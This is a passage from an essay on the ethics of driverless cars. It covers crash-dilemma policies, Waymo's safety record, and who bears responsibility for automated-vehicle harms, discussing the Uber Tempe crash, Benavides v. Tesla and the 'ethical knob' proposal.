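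Von Hugo of Mercedes is the only manager at a car company to have spoken openly about crash dilemmas, and Mercedes retracted his remark. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reports his reasoning that a crash is chaotic, and if a car sacrifices its occupants, there is no way to know what will happen next to the people it has spared, "So you save the ones you know you can save." Uncertainty does favour the passenger in some cases. Suppose the car can give either its one passenger a 90 per cent chance of surviving or a pedestrian a 50 per cent chance, and whoever it does not protect will die. If the aim is to save the most lives, it should protect the passenger. But if there are two pedestrians, each with a 50 per cent chance, protecting them saves 1.0 lives on average, while protecting the passenger saves 0.9. Von Hugo's reason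 therefore doesn't justify a rule that the car must always save its occupants.

Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, soon said that the remark had been misquoted. Its statement, printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, said that no programmer or machine has the right to "weigh the value of human lives". Daimler said that it had never decided to favour occupants, that German law does not permit choosing one person over another, and that it would follow the law and whatever society finds acceptable. It said it was concentrating on cars that avoid dilemmas altogether.

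If the planner has to compare paths that endanger different people, engineers who refuse to weigh those risks are still setting a policy. They can count everyone's risk equally, giving each person a weight of 1, or leave risk out of the comparison, which did far more harm in Geisslinger's simulations than counting it. Driving cautiously enough to avoid most dilemmas is also a policy, and a good one, but it still trades other people's safety against the length of the journey. Daimler's statement is better evidence that the company faced legal and public pressure over the choice than that it had avoided making one.

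### Deployment as a choice

People have to decide to put a company's cars on the road before those cars can treat anyone well or badly. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts this record with the company's trouble with regulators. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. The gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

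An independent study supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Given this record, keeping driverless cars off the road is also a decision about who gets hurt. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and argues that our harsher standard for machines delays cars that would save many of them. Carr had earlier written that a rule that no robot may fire without a person's approval "reflects a moral choice", because in some situations it will lead to soldiers' deaths.

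But the people who decide whether to deploy the cars also decide where, and a good overall average can hide a problem on one kind of road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. The company and the state could both accept the 82 per cent figure and still conclude that the cars should stay on city streets for now.

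Waymo's change to more assertive driving does not seem to have made serious crashes much more common. The company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers when Bindley wrote in December 2025, and 94 per cent fewer when Slotkin wrote the following July. But these are running totals that include miles driven before the change, and Waymo presumably changed other things too, so a small effect could easily not show up in them.

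### A small change across a large fleet

Small effects are important because every car in a fleet can run the same software. Suppose that a company's cars pass cyclists 100 million times a year, and that one pass in 10 million seriously injures the cyclist. That makes ten injured cyclists a year. A manager then approves a setting that lets the cars pass a little closer, so that they spend less time waiting for a gap, and the rate rises to 1.5 in 10 million:

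100,000,000 × 1.5 / 10,000,000 = 15 injured cyclists

The additional risk in each pass is 1 in 20 million, which no cyclist would notice. The same change of habit would hardly matter in an individual driver either. Someone who passes 200 cyclists a year for fifty years makes 10,000 passes, so the change would add a 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody in a lifetime. Nearly all drivers who made it would never hurt anyone as a result and could reasonably think of themselves as careful, but the manager can expect five more serious injuries every year.

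Closer passes also save time. If each saves two seconds, passengers and the drivers behind them gain at least 55,000 hours a year, or about 11,000 hours for each additional injury. Whoever approves the setting accepts that trade-off, even if, unlike Ford's analysts, they haven't seen the figures.

A good safety record would not reveal the choice. If human drivers would have injured 50 cyclists in the same number of passes, the company could truthfully advertise 80 per cent fewer injuries with the old setting and 70 per cent fewer with the new one, and both figures would sound excellent. One year's injury count would not be conclusive either, because chance alone would produce fifteen or more injuries in about one year in twelve with the old setting. The company would have to estimate the risk before changing the setting, and only it has the data to do so.

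This example supports the third premise better than the school bus does. Nobody has to choose between two people in an emergency, and no single pass looks like a dilemma. A person makes the moral trade-off when choosing the setting.

### Averages and particular situations

Carr accepted that designers had always made moral calculations, often weighing safety against cost, but he thought those judgements were generalisations based on averages. A driverless car, he argued, evaluates a particular situation as it happens and takes an action with particular consequences. If he is right, the third premise fails, because the manager has decided only about cyclists in general and the car makes the decision about the cyclist ahead.

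Scott Wilson called this a distinction without a difference. An airbag's sensors also take readings from a particular crash as it happens, and a driverless car's response to its readings will depend on averages that somebody has coded. Finkelstein offered spam filters as another example. The filter examines a single message, but people choose the default settings, which determine how often somebody loses an important email.

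One of Carr's own examples supports Wilson. Carr imagined a military robot that sees a man in civilian clothes acting suspiciously as a vehicle full of soldiers approaches. From past patterns of behaviour, it calculates a 68 per cent chance that he is about to set off a bomb. That figure is an average over people who behaved like this, even though the robot applies it to one man. Chet replied that the robot would signal the soldiers to retreat. If it signalled too late and they came to harm, its makers would release a new version that gives the signal at 55 per cent. Whoever lowers the threshold makes a single decision for every future case between 55 per cent and the old level.

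The Munich planner also combines individual measurements with averages. It measures each cyclist's position and speed, but it estimates the likely harm from American crash records and applies the same weights to every cyclist.

Carr's point still has some force, because a planner has far more to respond to than an airbag does. Airbag designers can test most of the crash speeds that matter. Nobody can test every arrangement of people on a road, so a planner's designers will have settled what it does in countless situations they have never considered. Similarly, someone who learns the rules of multiplication has a settled answer for any two numbers but has never worked out most of the products. When software evaluates situations on the road, the people who set the policy know less about its results. Carr was therefore right that something changes, but it doesn't follow that the car has any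 discretion of its own.

Carr also didn't mention that an airbag mainly affects the people inside the car, whereas a driverless car's planner balances their safety against that of strangers. This difference counts against him because it makes choosing the planner's settings more clearly a moral decision than choosing an airbag's.

### Side effects and cases nobody foresaw

The claim that people chose everything a car does is a weaker part of the objection. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Slotkin writes that Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as they were programmed to, and sometimes asked a remote team to confirm before they went on. The requests came in faster than the team could answer them, and cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard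 lights blinking while other drivers honked and went around them. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 such junctions.

People at Waymo had decided that a car unable to determine how to proceed should stop and request guidance. This rule is sensible for one car but works badly when it applies to a whole fleet at once. It would be misleading to say that the company chose to block those junctions unless someone had considered a blackout on that scale and accepted the result.

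Side effects that people do foresee are different. The manager in the cyclist example doesn't want anyone injured, and would be glad if the cars could pass closer without injuries. But if the manager has seen the estimate, the five injuries are part of what they approved. According to the doctrine of double effect, which Foot was discussing when she introduced her tram, harm that someone intends is harder to justify than harm they only foresee. On that view, the manager has done something less bad than a person who aims at cyclists, but has still made a decision about them.

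Waymo's assertive driving may have had side effects that are harder to classify. Police in San Bruno stopped one of its cars for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, and Bindley saw another change lanes without signalling. In *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an interview from the American public radio broadcaster KRWG, she said the company had made its cars more assertive on purpose but had not set out to make them bend the rules. Nobody has shown that the new policy caused the U-turn, and the car may have missed a sign. If the policy did cause it, whether anyone chose the U-turn depends on what Waymo's engineers expected when they made the change.

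Borenstein and colleagues endorse a rule that the people who design, develop or deploy a computing system are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, including those they did not foresee. The rule leaves much open to dispute, because a driverless car may contain 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet, and the researchers admit that what a designer should be able to foresee is debatable.

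The rule is about responsibility, though, and people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't decide on. A driver who forgets to check a mirror and hits a motorcyclist didn't decide to hit him, but may well be to blame. Defenders of the embedded-choice objection, which is about decisions, therefore shouldn't claim that someone at the company decided every outcome. Nobody decided what happened in the blackout, and the same is often true when a network learns to drive, because it can acquire behavior that no one wrote down.

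Even if nobody at Waymo decided to block the junctions, it doesn't follow that the cars did. Each car followed its rule, and the result was a traffic jam. Some harmful outcomes don't result from anyone's decision, human or machine, until they have happened once and the company has to decide whether to change the rule.

### Who practises machine ethics

The premises of this objection support machine ethics, although its conclusion, that nothing moral is left for the machine, sounds like a refutation. The first premise is that a car's treatment of people follows from a policy about risk. When the car's software applies that policy by comparing people's risks, somebody has already built ethical considerations into its processing, which is the whole aim of machine ethics. The people who practise machine ethics therefore include product managers and engineers who may never have heard of it. The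 objection does count against Marcus's wording if a machine that "has" an ethical system is supposed to be its author.

The more general a company's policy is, the more it leaves for the car to decide. Suppose one company programs its cars always to leave cyclists 1.5 metres, so that a car only has to measure the distance. Another programs its cars to take the path with the least total risk and work out the distance themselves, which might be two metres on an empty road and less when a lorry is coming the other way. Such a car has to resolve a conflict between the cyclist's safety and its passenger's, and its engineers could not say in advance what distance it would choose on a given street. This is close to what Moor wanted from an explicit ethical agent, even though people selected the principle.

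When one person writes a rule and another applies it, we usually think both tasks have a moral side. For example, a hospital committee writes a rule about which patients to treat first, and a nurse applies it to the people in the waiting room. The nurse can notice that the rule is about to produce a terrible result and refuse to follow it, whereas a planner that adds up risks has no way to notice this. So the objection is right that the car cannot question its policy, but it is too strong if it means that applying a general principle to a street full of people is not part of ethics.

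The two designs also need different kinds of inspection. Anyone who can read the first company's code can find the 1.5-metre figure. An inspector would have to test the second company's cars in many situations to measure how much room they give cyclists.

The objection is perhaps most useful for drawing attention to meetings where nobody may think they are discussing ethics. "Confidently assertive" is a product manager's phrase. A team could discuss it in terms of journey times and complaints from other drivers, and set a passing distance without anyone mentioning injured cyclists. De George held that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. Cyclists bear some of the risk even though they haven't bought anything from the company, and it is hard to see why the company should tell them any less.

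## Whether responsibility always lies with the people who set the policy

The manager who lets a fleet pass closer to cyclists has seen the estimate of five more serious injuries a year and could have turned the change down. If a cyclist is then hurt, the manager is an obvious person to blame. But responsibility for what a driverless car does may not always lie with the people who set its policy. A car might do harm that nobody at the company could have foreseen, or hundreds of employees might each contribute too little to deserve blame. The fault might also lie with someone who had no say in the policy, such as a driver who was supposed to be watching the road.

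### Control and foresight

Blame usually requires control and foresight, but a person may have had both long before the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but could have left the keys at home.

It is less clear how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. The manager doesn't know which cyclists will be hurt, on which streets or in which month. If blame required that much detail, nobody could blame a company for knowingly selling contaminated food, since the company doesn't know who will eat it. It seems to be enough to foresee the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is. Much of the argument about machines that learn depends on whether this is right.

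### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody meets the conditions for blame for what such machines do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave and the operator agrees to use it as the manual directs. The manufacturer is to blame if the machine departs from the specification, and the operator is to blame for ignoring the manual.

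Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because it comes to behave in ways that the manufacturer never specified and the operator cannot check. What a neural network has learned is spread over a great many numbers, which nobody can read as explicit rules. In reinforcement learning, the machine improves by trial and error, so some of its mistakes are part of the method rather than faults in workmanship. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. In his view, society could either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that its traditional ideas could not close.

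This fits driverless cars less well than it seems to. Carmakers generally train a network, test it, and install the same fixed version in many cars, so they can examine the exact version that will drive. Dagda and colleagues found that their model never gave way to pedestrians by running it on a few thousand new images. A company that sold such a model without a similar test could hardly say that its behaviour was unforeseeable.

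Some failures would get through any reasonable set of tests. Suppose a network has driven past millions of simulated pedestrians and then fails to recognise a man carrying a large mirror. Nobody at the company thought of the mirror, but they all knew that networks sometimes fail on things missing from their training, and that people may get hurt when this happens. Matthias's argument depends on the premise that this general knowledge is not enough for blame, and the contaminated food example suggests that it often is enough.

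### Releasing a known risk

Johnson's reply about learning software is that people who release something unpredictable are taking a risk. This places responsibility in the decision to release the software, rather than in what happens at the moment of the crash. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but is to blame if it bites one, because they controlled whether it got in. On this view, knowing little about how a network will behave can make a company more blameworthy, because its ignorance was a reason to keep the cars off the road or restrict where they went.

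However, taking a risk isn't always wrong. Waymo's cars have a much better safety record than human drivers. Suppose a few of their crashes came from errors that no sensible test would have caught. The people who released the cars foresaw some injuries of this sort, but had good reason to expect far fewer injuries than human drivers would cause. Similarly, a surgeon who carefully performs a worthwhile operation is not to blame when the patient dies of a rare complication.

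The victim may still feel wronged, since the car did something no careful driver would have done. That may be a responsibility gap, but it arises because the risk was worth taking, and it would exist even if engineers had written every line of the software by hand.

Passengers also help to create the risk. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) that the users of driverless cars could bear responsibility as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Everyone who uses such a car exposes other people to much the same danger, and only luck determines whose car hits somebody, so it would be unfair to put the whole burden on the unlucky user. This is a sensible way to share costs, but it doesn't assign blame, so it does not close Matthias's responsibility gap.

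### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. He pointed out that holding people responsible can mean asking them to explain what they did, treating their action as a sign of what they care about, or demanding that they make amends. These practices are not all appropriate under the same conditions. An engineer who could not have foreseen a crash can still owe the victim's family an explanation. Tigard thinks that our practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology, and that some of them could even extend to the machines.

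He is persuasive about explanation and repair. After the San Francisco blackout, people could reasonably expect Waymo to explain why its cars had stopped and to change the rule, whether or not anyone at the company had been careless. But Matthias was mainly concerned with blame, and a family that wants to know who is to blame for a death may not be satisfied with other kinds of responsibility.

Peter Königs argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that people who worry about these gaps have not said clearly enough when one occurs or why it would be bad. A company still has a reason to prevent deaths when nobody can be blamed for them, because a court can make it pay without finding anyone blameworthy. This weakens the worry that gaps would make companies careless. It is also hard to see what blaming the people in charge would add if they took every reasonable care.

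A better reason to worry is that people might punish someone who doesn't deserve it. John Danaher predicted in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people would still want to punish someone for harm done by robots, even when nobody deserved it. A responsibility gap could therefore do harm even if Königs is right that a harm without a culprit is not bad in itself.

### Many hands

Large organisations produced a similar problem before cars could learn. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive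 overdoses in the 1980s after failures by a number of people.

Some invented figures show how this could happen with a driverless test car. Suppose the software fails to identify a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, a backup system fails to brake once in 50, and the person supervising the car is looking away one time in five. If these failures are independent, the car will hit a pedestrian in

1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1 in 250,000 encounters

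The perception team, the braking team and the supervisor can each truthfully say that someone else would nearly always have caught their mistake. If a manager then gives supervisors longer shifts and they look away twice as often, the rate rises to 1 in 125,000, and the manager's decision has doubled the number of deaths with no change to the software.

There are two arguments for excusing everyone when many people contribute to a harm. The weaker one is that each person's share of the blame is too small to matter, but blame doesn't have to be divided into shares. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, neither can claim to be only half to blame. Derek Parfit argued against the same mistake, which he called the share-of-the-total view, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

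Engineers are less to blame for a danger they could not have known about. An engineer on the perception team may have no way of knowing that the braking team has assumed perception will hardly ever fail, or that the supervisors are tired. In that case the fault may lie with whoever should have had someone review the whole system. Sometimes that is a specific person, such as a head of safety. If the company never created that job, it is less clear who is to blame.

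### The company as the one to blame

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can itself be an agent, with judgements and aims that are not simply those of its members, and that it can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it has to face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to pick one of them.

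Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a car, and agree that it is safe only if it both detects people well enough at night and brakes early enough:

| | Detects people well enough | Brakes early enough | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
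| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent. One way for a company to keep its views consistent is to vote on the separate questions and accept whatever conclusion follows from the answers. This company would then judge the car safe and release it, although two of its three directors think it is unsafe. That judgement belongs to the company, not to most of the people who run it.

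Critics object that a company has no feelings, so when a court punishes it, its shareholders, employees or customers will suffer instead. Another worry is that managers could avoid blame by shifting it to the company. List and Pettit reply that blaming the company doesn't mean excusing its members. Directors B and C agreed to the procedure and could have objected when they saw where it led. If nobody blamed companies, people could escape responsibility for a harmful scheme by setting up a company to carry it out.

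The claim that a company can be responsible seems partly right, because companies can respond to criticism, investigate themselves and change their policies, which a car's planner cannot do. If so, responsibility can still lie with whoever set the policy, but that may be an organisation, and there may be no person in it who is to blame for the whole.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The Uber crash in Tempe involved nearly all of these difficulties. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and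 Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents in the United States.

The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg because of how it was designed. The investigators found that it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes their finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the collision, too late to brake safely and avoid her.

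Even then it did not brake hard. To stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, Uber's engineers had made the software wait one second after it detected an emergency. At a little over 40 miles per hour, the car would travel about 19 metres in that time. They had also limited how hard it could brake, and if that much braking would not prevent a collision, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car only gently. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) notes that Volvo's own emergency brakes had been switched off. Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators, its brakes avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the others.

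Uber relied on the operator as the final safeguard, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The Tempe police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's members approved the probable cause 3–0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Yet the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions"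 by an organisation that had not put safety first. Visual Expert found it highly surprising that investigators who accepted all this still pointed to the operator. ISHN read the same findings as putting most of the blame on Uber.

The NTSB does not decide who is to blame, so its finding of "probable cause" is only limited evidence of who was responsible. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

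This was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the risks could be foreseen without predicting what a network would learn. People sometimes cross roads away from crossings, and a one-second delay matters in an emergency. Several people at Uber probably had the control and knowledge that blame requires. But the decisions were spread among them, and a court convicted only the person in the driver's seat.

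### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, after years in which automation had done most of the flying. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion covered only those mistakes.

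Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, as Uber was paying her to do, so there is some reason to blame her. But it was known well before 2018 that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. Uber had her do this alone, at night, with few checks on whether she was watching. Elish's idea explains why the inquiry should not end with Vasquez, even if she was at fault.

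### Experiments on shared control

People who read about imaginary crashes seem to make a similar judgement. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, and a different group of colleagues described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car, and the second could override the main one. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

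In some stories, only one driver made a mistake. For example, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian. People put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories, both drivers were at fault, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. In those cases, people blamed the machine less than the human.

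The Tempe crash was of this second kind, as are most crashes in which a driver has relied too much on driver assistance. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in the automated part of such cars. They warned against letting juries set safety standards through their verdicts and suggested that national laws might be needed.

Their finding, however, is based on readers' reactions to a few sentences about an imaginary crash. Jurors hear a good deal about what a manufacturer knew and which safeguards it considered. These readers were told nothing about either, so they had little reason to blame the machine's makers for anything except the mistake itself.

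### Benavides v. Tesla

In the summer of 2025, a Florida jury heard a case about alleged defects in Tesla's Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Autopilot had by then been implicated in more than a dozen deaths in the United States, but no court had made a significant finding of liability. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel is still the driver while it is on.

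Most of the undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom issued before the trial. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in his Model S with Autopilot on. The system would not go faster than 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him of any of them or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction and knocked the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

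McGee never denied his part. "I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla should have foreseen this and designed the car accordingly. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features they said were missing: *geofencing*, a restriction that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road; a camera to check that the driver was paying attention; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

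The argument about geofencing illustrates responsibility for a policy. Tesla's manual warned that the steering feature was intended for use "only on highways and limited-access roads", but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions for which they were designed, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla disputes that the recommendation carried much weight and says that the regulator with power over carmakers rejected it.

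Bloom dismissed two claims before the trial, including one that McGee's car had a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom ruled that a manufacturing defect affects a particular product, while a design defect affects a whole product line. Nobody had shown that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. The jury therefore had to judge choices that Tesla had made for all its customers.

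Tesla responded that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs' experts had not identified a 2019 car with all the features they wanted. They also conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Tesla added that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few people to be reckless while it protects everyone else.

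Tesla's strongest point is the one about other cars, because it concerns what a careful company could have been expected to do at the time. The claim that McGee was the only cause is weaker. McGee testified that he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and a company that makes inattention feel safe can share the blame for it with the driver. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers made this argument about the name "Autopilot". But McGee also testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, which makes it harder to say how much the name misled him.

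In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It put the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's bill was:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages = about $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. The jurors blamed the driver more than the company, which is consistent with the experiments by Awad and colleagues. But they also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which is hard to call a weak reaction to the company's part in the crash.

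The verdict is also evidence that responsibility does not always lie with the people who set the policy. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, who had set none of the car's policies. A Level 4 car would have no driver to share the fault, but a pedestrian, another motorist or a mechanic who ignored a broken sensor might still be partly to blame.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict turns manufacturers into insurers against every misuse of their products. It pointed out that the plaintiffs did not want geofencing and cameras in all cars, only in cars with a system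 like Autopilot. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk of a lawsuit by leaving out driver assistance, even though such systems may save lives.

The worry about incentives is fair, but there is a reason to require more of a car with Autopilot, just as a house with a swimming pool needs a fence that the house next door does not. American regulators concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to rely on it while doing too little to keep them attentive. They reached this conclusion after McGee's crash, so it is better evidence of whether the design was dangerous than of what Tesla knew in 2019.

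The punitive damages are more vulnerable. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter", and in February 2025 a state appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds the argument that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This isn't convincing by itself, because someone can contribute less to a death than another person and still behave very badly. Bloom had ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla did, since it had refused to geofence Autopilot despite warnings.

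Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Whether that means the full compensatory damages or only Tesla's share is a technical question with a moral side. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million. The Chamber defends the lower limit with an example. A company that was 1 per cent responsible for losses of $1 million would owe $10,000 in compensation, but on Bloom's reading it could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

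The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower limit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* opposes their request, partly because the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an outside researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. If the judges remove only the punitive damages, Tesla will still owe about $43 million, and the finding that it was one-third responsible will stand.

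## Who may decide the rules: owners, companies or the law

The Florida jury judged Tesla's choices more than six years after the crash. Somebody has to make such choices before a car goes on sale, and Carr asked whose morality they should reflect. Owners, companies and lawmakers already make some of these choices. Tesla's customers pick a driving profile, Waymo's managers made its cars more assertive, and Germany's traffic law has included a rule about unavoidable crashes since 2021.

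### Letting owners choose

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a car whose passenger selects one of three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the impartial setting, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. On the egoistic setting, it always protects its passengers. The car estimates the risks and steers, but the passenger chooses the principle and might change it when a child is on board.

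Their main argument is legal. If a human driver can survive only by hitting pedestrians, the law may excuse the driver under the defence of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and many legal systems would not extend the defence that far. Contissa and colleagues think that no jurisdiction would let a programmer decide that a car should kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. A knob returns the choice to someone whose own life is at stake. That person might still have to pay compensation, and an insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

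Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) also worried about programmers making decisions for drivers. It described a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either go over the cliff or risk killing them. The driver of an ordinary car makes that choice, but in a highly automated car a programmer has made it in advance. The commission thought that even if the programmer chose correctly, people would no longer decide for themselves in matters of life and death.

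Neither argument for the knob is strong. The necessity defence requires a present danger, and there is none when somebody turns a knob in the garage. Contissa and colleagues answer that the passenger foresaw the danger when choosing the setting, but the programmer's choice is hard to excuse precisely because the death is planned in advance. The self-government argument is weak because the children on the hillside have no say, whether a programmer or a passenger decides.

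The knob looks more dangerous once the outcomes are uncertain. Contissa and colleagues replace the three settings with a continuous scale, on which the passenger's life and a stranger's life have weights that add up to 1. The car then compares its options:

cost of an option = weight of the person it endangers × probability that the person dies

Suppose the passenger sets the weights at 0.6 for their own life and 0.4 for a pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of going straight would be 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

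A passenger could also set the weights at 0.99 for their own life and 0.01 for a pedestrian's. The car would then accept a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian (a weighted risk of 0.009) to spare its passenger a 1 per cent chance of dying (a weighted risk of 0.0099). Contissa and colleagues recognise that legislators would have to decide how far passengers may favour themselves. Any limit on the knob, however, would move part of the choice from the passenger to the legislature.

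The knob also leaves many choices to somebody else. If the passenger is safe but the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues would have it minimise deaths whatever the setting. An empty robotaxi has nobody to set the knob, and two strangers sharing a taxi may want different settings.

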